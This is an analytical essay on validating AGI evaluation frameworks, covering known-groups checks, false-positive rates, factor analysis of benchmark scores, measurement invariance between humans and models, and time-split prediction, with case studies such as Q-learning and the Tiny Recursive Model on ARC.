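A verdict can stay the same under every choice of average, harness and human sample and still be wrong, because a much simpler system would also have passed. Testers can check for this by giving the test to systems whose relative ability people already agree on and seeing whether the scores rank them correctly. Psychologists call this a known-groups check. For example, a new anxiety questionnaire should give higher scores to people waiting for surgery than to people on holiday.

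Testers can learn much more about how an AGI test handles narrow systems than about how it handles general ones. They can already look for false positives by running the test on chess programs and networks trained on one kind of puzzle, which almost everyone agrees are narrow. But they can only estimate how often a real AGI would pass, using the share of people who pass as a rough guide. A general machine might fail for reasons that don't affect people, such as a clumsy interface, or pass more easily because it never gets tired.

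### How much a pass should change someone's mind

False positives matter most when general systems are rare. Suppose someone gives a new system a 10% chance of being general before seeing any results, and that general systems pass the test 95% of the time and narrow ones 30% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such systems, 95 of the 100 general ones would pass, but so would 270 of the 900 narrow ones. Only 95 of the 365 passes, or 26%, would come from general systems.

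In symbols, if p is the initial probability, s the pass rate of general systems and f the pass rate of narrow ones, the probability after a pass is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

| Narrow systems that pass | General systems that pass | Probability of being general after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 95% | 26% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 95% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |

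The last row covers the case where people are poor stand-ins for general systems and only 70% of those systems would pass. The probability that a passing system is general falls slightly, from 26% to 21%, while the probability that a failing system is general rises more than fivefold. So when a system passes, the false-positive rate, which testers can measure now, matters more than the pass rate among general systems, which they have to guess.

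A sample for measuring how often narrow systems pass a test should include systems built or tuned for that test, since those are the most likely to pass without being general. A thousand calculators would all fail a test of conversation, which would show very little. The sample should also be large, because if none of ten narrow systems passes, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Getting that limit below 5% takes about 60 failures and no passes. These figures assume a random sample of narrow systems, which nobody has. The measured rate also goes out of date, because a prize for passing gives people a reason to build new narrow systems.

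### A simple program that kept up with people

Early tests based on Legg and Hutter's formula worked well as long as only machines took them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness scored five learning programs and one that acts at random. When the programs had enough time to learn, their scores ranked them in the order the researchers expected. Random play scored zero, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of Hutter's theoretical agent, scored highest.

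Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, reports a similar success with another test from the same family. The player moves between connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, move through the same cells in a repeating pattern, and the player gains points by landing on Good's cell and loses them by landing on Evil's. Insa Cabrera tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. In one game of 10,000 moves, random play averaged about 0 points per move, a simple rule of following Good whenever it was within reach averaged about 0.5, and Q-learning averaged about 0.63. A program that could see Good's and Evil's next moves averaged 0.83.

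Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, then gave the test to people. Q-learning and 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department played the same seven games, which had three to nine cells and 350 moves in total, or about 20 minutes for a person. Players had to work out for themselves which symbol was Good. The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.506). Both did worse in games where Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, so the scores were not just noise.

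A study of 20 people can easily miss a real difference, but a rough calculation from the published statistics puts Q-learning's true lead between −0.05 and +0.09, so people probably don't have the large advantage one would expect on a test of general intelligence. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the people, because the researchers had chosen Q-learning's two settings by trying 400 combinations on similar games, with 1,000 sessions for each. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues acknowledge that most of the study's flaws favoured Q-learning, but they still conclude that the test is not general enough, because they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent.

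A year later, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offered several explanations in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (2012). The games were small enough for Q-learning to list most of the situations that could arise. Good and Evil never reacted to the player. The games were also independent of each other, so people couldn't apply what they had learned from one game to the next. The team thought the test was a step in the right direction but missed some components of intelligence.

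The result counts against this test more than against Legg and Hutter's formula, which the test simplified in many ways. But one suspected fault does come from the formula. The 2011 paper argues that the formula's preference for simple environments leaves too little room for rich interaction.

A test can therefore rank machines sensibly but fail when people are included. IQ tests, conversely, are informative about people, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work in which a relatively simple program scored well on them. A known-groups check on one kind of test-taker doesn't show that the test can compare different kinds.

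### Tasks that seemed to need general intelligence

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as signs of intelligence that fell out of use once machines outperformed people at them. Researchers had also argued that serious progress in chess would produce insights useful for real-world problems, but Schaul and colleagues say it didn't. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, reject chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! as measures of machine intelligence because each is a specific task, however complex.

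In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. Each one contains an ambiguous pronoun, as in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." People know at once that "it" means the trophy, and that it would mean the suitcase if "big" were changed to "small." A machine would supposedly need common sense to get both right. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences scored about 90%, although few people thought those models had general intelligence. That year, researchers published WinoGrande, a much larger set, after filtering out many sentences that could be solved by word association. The best model at the time scored 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. Later models closed much of that gap.

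ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of puzzles, stayed difficult for longer. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that the best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved 21% of the hidden puzzles. The record was 30% in 2023 and 53.5% in 2024. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a different hidden set meant to be about as difficult, at an estimated computing cost of $346,000. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but wrote that ARC-AGI "is not an acid test for AGI". ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

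Pfister and Jud explain how a system could do well on these puzzles without much intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rules combine a small number of operations, such as mirroring a grid or changing a colour, so a program can try one combination after another and check each against the examples before it submits an answer. Most problems outside mathematics and games don't allow this. Someone deciding whether to move to another country, for example, has no complete list of options and can't try out thousands of them first.

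They also claim that o3 solved the puzzles this way. OpenAI has not published enough about o3 for outsiders to confirm this claim, but the point about the format doesn't depend on it.

McPherson (2021) argued in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* that no single task can show general intelligence, because a general system has to adapt to situations nobody prepared it for. McPherson recommended large sets of unseen tasks instead and gave ARC as one of two examples. ARC is a better test than a chess match, but its tasks are unseen only in their details. They all have the same format, which developers can build a system around.

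### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, did so with a very small network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has 7 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, and does not process language. For ARC, it takes in a coloured grid and produces another, which it improves over up to 16 rounds. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on ARC puzzles and 160 similar ones, making about 1,000 variants of each by swapping colours and by turning, flipping or shifting the grids. Training took about three days on four powerful graphics processors.

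| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Undisclosed | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The comparison is approximate, because several of the language models' scores come from an earlier paper. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro can translate, write programs and discuss history, while TRM can only fill in grids and needs separate training for each kind of puzzle. The version of TRM that did best on difficult sudokus, scoring 87.4%, solved none of the mazes even after training on mazes. Anyone who reads ARC scores as a measure of general intelligence would have to rank TRM above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every system in the table scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2, but TRM still scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

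In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) investigated how the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) gets its results. They used a trained copy published by ARC Prize, which scored 40% on 400 public puzzles. Part of that score came from attempting 1,000 variants of each puzzle and submitting the most common answer, since the model scored 29.25% with a single attempt. The repeated refinement that gives the model its name contributed little, since accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of four steps.

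TRM receives a label with each puzzle. In the most revealing experiment, the researchers replaced these labels with blank or random ones, and the score fell to zero even though the grids were the same. They suggest that the network uses the label to retrieve a stored procedure for that particular puzzle. They don't think the answers leaked, but they doubt that the network could easily handle a new puzzle for which it had no label, although a person can attempt one on sight.

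ARC Prize gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper first place in its paper award, as *ARC Prize 2025* records, and TRM is impressive for its size. One could also argue that the result is to ARC's credit. The puzzles deliberately require little knowledge, so a small network with hardly any ought to be able to do well. That's a fair defence of ARC as a test of finding rules in grids. It doesn't help anyone who wants to treat the score as a measure of general intelligence, and for that purpose TRM is close to a false positive. (It isn't quite one, because 44.6% is not a pass by any usual standard.)

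A year later, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) improved on the published TRM results by 5.4 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which would put its network at about 50% and 8% respectively. GPT-5 had already scored up to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. So the newer benchmark now separates the best language models from this family of networks, though other specialised systems may do better.

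### Is rejecting a passed test moving the goalposts?

People who think AGI is close, or already here, often complain that when a machine passes a test, critics decide the test never mattered. The complaint has some merit. McPherson says that people may later "downgrade" tasks that now seem to require general intelligence. If critics respond to every pass by proposing a new test, no result could ever change their minds.

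A known-groups check is useful only if testers will drop a test that fails it. A doctor who finds that a pregnancy test comes out positive for men should stop using it, and nobody would accuse her of unfairly changing the standard. With AGI tests, however, outsiders can't easily tell whether testers rejected a test because a narrow system passed it or because they disliked the result.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues are an awkward case because they turned against their own test when it gave a result they did not expect. Separate evidence that Q-learning is narrow supports them. In another of Insa-Cabrera's experiments, all the programs played in the same space at once, without competing for points. The best strategy had not changed, and the simple rule of following Good worked as well as before, but Q-learning did worse because the extra players multiplied the number of situations in its table.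 Someone who had never seen the human scores could have concluded from this that Q-learning is narrow.

It also helps if critics say what exactly is wrong with the test. Pfister and Jud list three reasons that people have given for dismissing earlier successes:

- The system fails if the task changes slightly. This is the best reason, because anyone can change the task and see.
- The intelligence came from the programmers. Outsiders can check this too, at least if they can find out what the programmers built in.
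- The method, such as trying a huge number of possibilities, isn't intelligent. This is weak by itself, because it doesn't identify anything that the system can't do.

Critics who say a system passed by a shortcut should be able to predict that it will do worse, and people won't, on a version of the task where the shortcut fails. WinoGrande tested this with new sentences chosen to make simple word associations less helpful. The best model did noticeably worse on them, while people still did well. If the model had coped as easily as people did, the critics should have accepted that it was not relying on those associations.

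The timing of a criticism is weaker evidence. A fault described before any machine passed the test is more credible than one noticed only afterwards. Pfister and Jud published their criticism of ARC-AGI-1 after o3's success, but the features they criticise had been public since 2019, and anyone can open a few puzzles and check for them.

By these standards, it was reasonable to stop treating high scores on ARC-AGI-1 as strong evidence of general intelligence. TRM's results justify this better than o3's do, because o3 is built on a language model that can do many other things, and part of the dispute over AGI is whether such a system is narrow.

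The same questions apply to people who move the goalposts closer, by adopting an easier definition of AGI once a system meets it.

### When people dispute the "narrow" label

Nobody seriously claims that Q-learning or TRM is general, but people disagree about whether language models are. When a language model passes a test, they also disagree about whether the result is a false positive, and the score can't settle the question.

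How testers label disputed systems can change the estimated false-positive rate a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 of 20 undisputedly narrow systems and 8 of 10 language models pass a test. If testers leave out the language models, the false-positive rate is 10%, and a pass raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to 51%, assuming as before that general systems pass 95% of the time. If they count the language models as narrow, the rate is 33%, and a pass raises the probability to only 24%. Someone who thinks language models are general wouldn't start from 10%.

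Leaving the disputed systems out seems better than counting them either way, because the test is supposed to help decide their status. But the remaining systems are mostly small or specialised, while a large language model is trained on far more material and has many more ways to pass without the intended ability. A false-positive rate measured on puzzle networks and chess programs may therefore be too low for the disputed systems. An evaluator can at least report the result both ways. If a decision would be the same at 24% as at 51%, the dispute doesn't affect it.

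People who disagree about whether a model is general can still agree that it remembers less from one day to the next when its memory feature is switched off. If the model's score on a test of long-term memory barely drops, something is wrong with the test. Testers can make similar comparisons for other abilities that developers can remove or restrict, such as vision. Nobody knows how to switch off generality, so these comparisons can support the separate parts of a framework but not its overall measure of generality.

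## Checking whether scores fit together and predict unseen tests

Most frameworks include claims about how their parts relate. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten domains separately, which is useful only if the ten scores carry different information. They also add up the scores, and the total is easier to interpret if the ten tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can check both assumptions using existing models' scores, then check whether those scores predict results on tests not used to produce them.

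### Factor analysis from a small table

Suppose that testers give four tests to a very large number of models, and that the scores correlate as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Algebra | Physics | Code repair | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Physics | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Code repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Web research | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |

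Every correlation is positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's test results in 1904 and proposed a single general factor, g, to explain it.

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that could have produced such a table. If there is only one factor, each test j has a loading λⱼ, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between tests j and k should be λⱼ × λₖ. If every test has a loading of about 0.71, the predicted correlation is 0.5 for every pair. That matches four of the six pairs but leaves 0.3 unexplained in each of the other two, algebra with physics and code repair with web research. A second factor, separating academic tests from practical ones, would account for the rest.

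Principal component analysis, a closely related method, turns the scores into weighted sums, called components, and ranks them by how much of the variance they capture. If each of the four tests has a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The first component is in effect their average and captures 2.8, or 70%. The second contrasts the academic tests with the practical ones and captures 0.8, or 20%. The other two capture 5% each.

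Researchers then decide how many components to keep. Parallel analysis, a common rule, keeps a component only if it captures more than the matching component would in random data. With very many models, every component of random data captures about 1, so the rule keeps the first component here and drops the second, even though the table contains two groups of tests. When a study uses this rule and reports "one factor", it means that no second factor was large enough to pass, and the tests may still measure different things.

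### A general factor describes a group of models

Correlations between tests can only be calculated across a group of models, so a strong general factor describes how those models differ from each other. It doesn't show that any of them is general. Three models that score 1%, 2% and 3% in algebra and 2%, 4% and 6% in physics give a perfect correlation, although none of them can do either subject. If every model got full marks on every test, their scores wouldn't differ and there would be no general factor.

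The choice of models also affects how strongly scores correlate. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation mostly disappears. Release date has a similar effect on AI models' scores, because developers work on many abilities at once and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates both points. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science). The first component, which he calls G, captured 90% of the variance, compared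 with the 40–60% typical of human tests. The share fell to 77% after he removed each benchmark's linear trend over time.

The "fall" in the title is the paper's least well-supported claim. On the five benchmarks, G accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the difference to laboratories starting to specialise, but each figure is based on only seven models. The figure for the following period was 64%, based on four models and four benchmarks. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any group large enough to test. Correlations also shrink when models are closer in ability, or when several approach full marks, so G could have weakened without any specialisation.

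He also argues that once G is removed, strength in one area comes at the expense of another, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were then negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Subtracting G would produce most of this pattern even without a trade-off, because G is very close to a plain average of the five scores. What remains after subtracting an average must sum to zero, so when some remainders are positive, others must be negative. For five tests with equally variable remainders, the average correlation would be −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, such as those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming.

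Benchmark correlations are calculated across a group of models, so a single model has none of its own. Krakauer's view that the claim that a model is approaching AGI should be a claim about the structure of its benchmark correlations therefore can't be right as it stands. Each model does have a G-score, which runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest. GPT-4's is 58, but adding a much stronger model to the sample would lower that score without any change in GPT-4.

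### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that scores on a good test should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same construct (convergent evidence) and less strongly with scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). They also recommended measuring each construct by several methods, because a shared method can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose that a reasoning test and a knowledge test each have a multiple-choice version and an essay version. Scores on the two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly than scores on the two multiple-choice tests. Otherwise, the scores may mostly reflect skill at multiple choice.

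Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure, with 17 for capabilities (knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation) and 39 for aspects of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They then dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably or barely separated them. One of the eight told models to answer in a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero.

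Benchmarks labelled as testing the same capability generally ranked models similarly, which is convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence was poor, because rankings on reasoning benchmarks often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Only summarisation had rankings distinct from those for the other capabilities.

Desai and colleagues found the same thing in the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-back answers in two ways, using either one ability estimate per model or a separate estimate for each benchmark. When one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, separate estimates improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method can detect a difference when there is one. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested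 whether a model refuses harmful requests and the other whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Benchmarks graded by a language model mostly clustered together. Some labels also looked wrong. BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, asks questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and accuracy scores on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked other bias benchmarks.

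If a framework builds its domain scores from existing datasets, as Hendrycks and colleagues partly do, a model's "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores could therefore measure nearly the same thing. But the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost all abilities will correlate across so wide a range. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general dimension behind these correlations. Their findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, which makes release date a less likely explanation but doesn't address size. So these benchmarks fail to separate reasoning from knowledge in a very mixed group of models, but better tests or a group of more similar models might separate them.

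### Two opposite verdicts on economic benchmarks

People who define AGI by economically valuable work need to know whether benchmarks of such work measure anything that academic ones miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a copy of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the main analysis. The four economic benchmarks were a test of command-line work, two tests of agents that use tools to complete tasks (one set in a bank), and GDPval.

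Parallel analysis kept one factor. The first component captured 9.53 of a possible 12, far above the 1.79 that random data could plausibly produce. The second captured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Under the rule Zhu had set in advance, the economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own.

Zhu then extracted three factors to see how dominant the first was. It explained 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variance the tests share. (Krakauer's 90% is a share of all variance, so the two figures are not comparable.) Release date accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505). Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15 Zhu had predicted, and its 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop.

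With three factors and scores adjusted for date, the economic benchmarks did load mainly on the same factor. A coding test that Zhu had classed as scientific and a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers also loaded mainly on it, so "economic" may be the wrong name for what the four tests have in common.

In the second half of the study, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, always testing the formula on configurations not used to fit it.

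| Information used | Variance in the hidden scores that it predicted |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |

The last two rows use ridge regression, a linear method. Three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 compared with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the hidden scores is 1. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors instead increased the error, by 0.23 and 0.18.

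The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods predicted less accurately even from the simple average, and with only 96 cases they can easily fit noise. However, Zhu did not specify in the plan which method would decide the question. File records date the plan to 59 minutes before the data, though Zhu published it only later. The advantage also averaged 0.048 across the other eight benchmarks, so it is not specific to economic ones. Because Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time, the other three could help to predict it. To test whether academic scores are enough, Zhu would need to hide all four together.

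Both verdicts can be right, as the invented table of four tests shows. Parallel analysis keeps only one component there. The plain average of the other three tests predicts 49% of the variance in algebra scores, but a formula that weights each test separately, with most of the weight on physics, predicts 66%. The second dimension is too small for parallel analysis to keep but large enough to improve the prediction. Similarly, a framework's total can be good enough to rank models while its separate scores are still worth publishing.

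### Does a score mean the same for people and machines?

All these studies compare models with other models, whereas most frameworks compare models with people. That requires measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing for both. In a simple case, a test-taker's expected score is

x = a + b·θ

where θ is the ability, b is how strongly the score depends on it, and a is the score at θ = 0. Comparing scores across the two groups is safe only if a and b are the same in both.

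Suppose that on a test of numerical reasoning, b = 10 for both people and machines, but a = 20 for people and a = 60 for machines, because machines never make mistakes when carrying a digit. A person with ability θ = 2 would score 40, and a machine with the same ability would score 80. Someone who used the human values of a and b to interpret the machine's score would conclude that its ability was 6.

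To check for invariance, researchers give the same questions to many people and many models, estimate a and b for each question in each group, and see whether the two groups' estimates differ by more than chance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues that without this check, nobody can treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's. If the check fails, the test may be flawed, the trait may work differently in models, or models may not have it.

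Personality questionnaires have clearly failed with language models. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues gave a standard questionnaire to three language models in 2023. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into five traits as people's answers do. The usual measure of internal consistency could still look acceptable, so a check that relied on it would have missed the problem.

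This shows that a questionnaire used on people for decades can stop working when a machine takes it, so anyone who wants to compare human and machine scores has to show that the test works for both. It doesn't show that ability tests fail too, since being agreeable doesn't help a model solve an equation. The check is also harder to run on machines, because variants of one model are not independent test-takers as people are. Burnell and colleagues' plan to give a large human sample the same tasks would supply the human half of the necessary data.

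### Whether human ability categories carry over

Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll categories of human ability. One argument for doing so is that if AGI means matching the breadth of human abilities, a well-researched list of those abilities is a sensible checklist, however machines work inside. The list also rests on very consistent results in people. Krakauer cites a 2004 study in which different, independently assembled sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95.

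The best statistical support from machines comes from a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who analysed 591 language models on twelve tests sorted into four broad abilities. Krakauer and Zhu report that the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Because the study covered so many models, the general factor is much better established than in Krakauer's own data. But the study supports only part of the human scheme. Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, so they preferred to call the general factor achievement rather than intelligence.

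In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) makes the most sweeping case against using the human categories, concluding that they are fundamentally incompatible with language models. Reddy tested eight models on four of the categories (the paper counts nine models but lists one twice). Two ways of grading the same answers, exact matching and a language-model judge, correlated at only 0.175.

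The evidence doesn't support this. When two graders disagree, at least one is grading badly, whatever the categories. The abstract also contradicts the tables. It reports exact-match accuracy close to zero on knowledge questions, while the tables give every model 100%, with judge scores from 25% to 62%. A scoring error seems the most likely explanation. Reddy instead calculates that so many perfect scores were practically impossible, but the calculation treats every answer as a coin toss, even though models are expected to know the answers. The study did not include a factor analysis or a test for measurement invariance.

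A better reason for doubt is that studies of models keep finding different groupings. Zhu notes that one study of 29 models found three factors and another study of 60 models found eight, partly because they used different rules for how many factors to keep. Zhu's own exploratory factors look like agent work, academic knowledge, and physics with hard reasoning. In Krakauer's leftover pairs, school arithmetic goes with programming rather than competition mathematics, which a domain called "mathematics" would not predict. These groupings are all loosely estimated, and none has replaced the human grouping.

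For now, human categories seem more useful for choosing what to test than for interpreting the results. It is worth knowing that a model fails every memory test, even if "memory" is not a single ability in a machine. But interpreting 7 points for reasoning and 4 for memory as amounts of the same abilities that people have would need evidence of invariance.

### Predicting results on other tests

Scores can fit together and still be useless outside the set of tests that produced them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether tests of common sense predict performance on other tasks that need it. They gave 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, four well-known commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande, and revised versions of all four. The same models then took eight further tests, including False Beliefs, which requires keeping track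 of what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, which requires following the physical consequences of a series of actions.

To make the check strict, they fitted a formula on five families of models and used it to predict the results of the sixth. R² is the share of variance predicted, and a negative value means the formula did worse than always guessing the average. With only model size and three unrelated benchmarks as inputs, the formula had an R² of about −0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised these to 0.48 and 0.45. It also raised R² to 0.24 for Presupposition, a test of what a sentence takes for granted. For the other five tests, the gains were absent or depended on how they scored the answers. Predictions for sarcasm were worse than guessing the average.

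The benchmark labels were also a poor guide to which benchmarks would predict each other. Overall, a benchmark correlated less with tests from its own area, such as social or physical reasoning, than with tests from other areas. Cleaning up the benchmarks did not help either. Most revised versions ranked the models much as the originals did. WinoGrande correlated at 0.88 with False Beliefs, while its paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35.

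Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the other tests. One had only 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is too noisy for anything to predict well. When Gevers and Daelemans held model size, family and the unrelated benchmarks constant, no correlation remained statistically significant, but a sample of 23 models could easily miss a real one. The models are also small or old by 2026 standards. Even so, a high commonsense score was clearly not a reliable sign of good performance across other tasks, and this study gives too little support for a framework that awards points for common sense on the basis of two datasets.

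In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. They had a language model rate each question on every scale, and called the resulting set of rated questions ADeLe. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a new question demands level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge, a model with abilities of 3 in reasoning and 5 in knowledge will probably fail because its reasoning ability is too low.

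They tested this with 15 language models and 63 tasks. Predictions from the demand ratings were better than those of systems that worked directly from the question text, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Unlike a G-score, an ability defined this way doesn't change when someone adds another model to the sample. However, the ratings depend on both the wording of the scales and the rater, and each model must be tested before anything can be predicted about it. The study therefore shows that a model's profile can help predict its results on new questions, but not that a relation found in old models will hold in new ones.

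The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, has the opposite design and gives each model a single number. Its basis is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by Ho, Denain and colleagues, who combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(αᵦ · (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, αᵦ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model with a capability of 3 would be expected to score 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 2 and 12% on one with difficulty 5, if α is 1 for both. Two models can therefore be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

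The drawback of Epoch's formula is that it assumes models differ along one dimension. It predicts that the more capable model will score higher on every benchmark, so it can't represent one model being better than another at mathematics but worse at using a computer. Zhu's results suggest that a single dimension is a good approximation for ranking models, since an average predicted 77% of the variance in a hidden benchmark, but that it leaves out some useful information. The units are also arbitrary, because Epoch sets the scale by assigning fixed values to two models, and no value on the scale marks AGI.

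### Predicting later models

Zhu divided configurations at random, so a model from June 2026 could help to predict another from the same month. Gevers and Daelemans held out whole families, which is harder, but not whole periods. Anyone using a framework to watch for AGI needs it to work on models that don't exist yet, and a time-split test imitates that situation:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and a target test that contributes nothing to the framework's score.
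2. Using only models released before the cutoff, fit a formula that predicts the target from the framework's score. Factor loadings, benchmark weights and averages must come from these models too, or information from the future will leak in.
3. Score the later models on the framework, and record a prediction for each before looking at its result on the target.
4. Make a second set of predictions from release date alone, by extending the earlier trend.
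5. Compare the errors.

Here is an invented example with a cutoff at the end of 2025:

| Model | Released | Predicted from framework score | Predicted from release date | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship A | January 2026 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Small model B | February 2026 | 41 | 53 | 38 |
| Flagship C | April 2026 | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Small model D | June 2026 | 52 | 65 | 49 |

Predictions from the framework miss by 3 points on average, and predictions from release date miss by 9.5. For the two flagships, the errors are 3 and 3.5, so the framework predicts almost no better than release date. The test therefore needs models that are unusually weak or strong for their release date. A chart showing a framework's scores rising with some other measure across flagship models is poor evidence, because almost any two measures of AI would rise together.

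Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto came close to this design in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024). They reduced benchmark scores to a few components, fitted formulas to weaker models' scores, and used them to predict stronger models' scores. For example, they predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from simpler, non-agent benchmarks. They split models by strength instead of date, which is arguably more relevant to AGI. This split doesn't check for contamination, which a split by date could catch because later models are more likely to have trained on a benchmark's questions.

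### Beyond the observed range

A relation that passes a time-split test can still break in the next generation of models. Suppose that success in long projects is limited by whichever is lower, a model's reasoning or its memory:

| Model | Reasoning | Memory | Success in projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| 2025 model | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 2026 model | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 2027 model | 80 | 50 | 50 |

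A formula based on reasoning alone fits the first two models perfectly and predicts the third exactly. For the fourth it predicts 80, but the result is 50. The earlier data could not have revealed the problem, because memory never varied and was never the limit. GPT-5 gets nearly full marks for knowledge and mathematics but none for storing new memories, which suggests that real models could run into similar limits.

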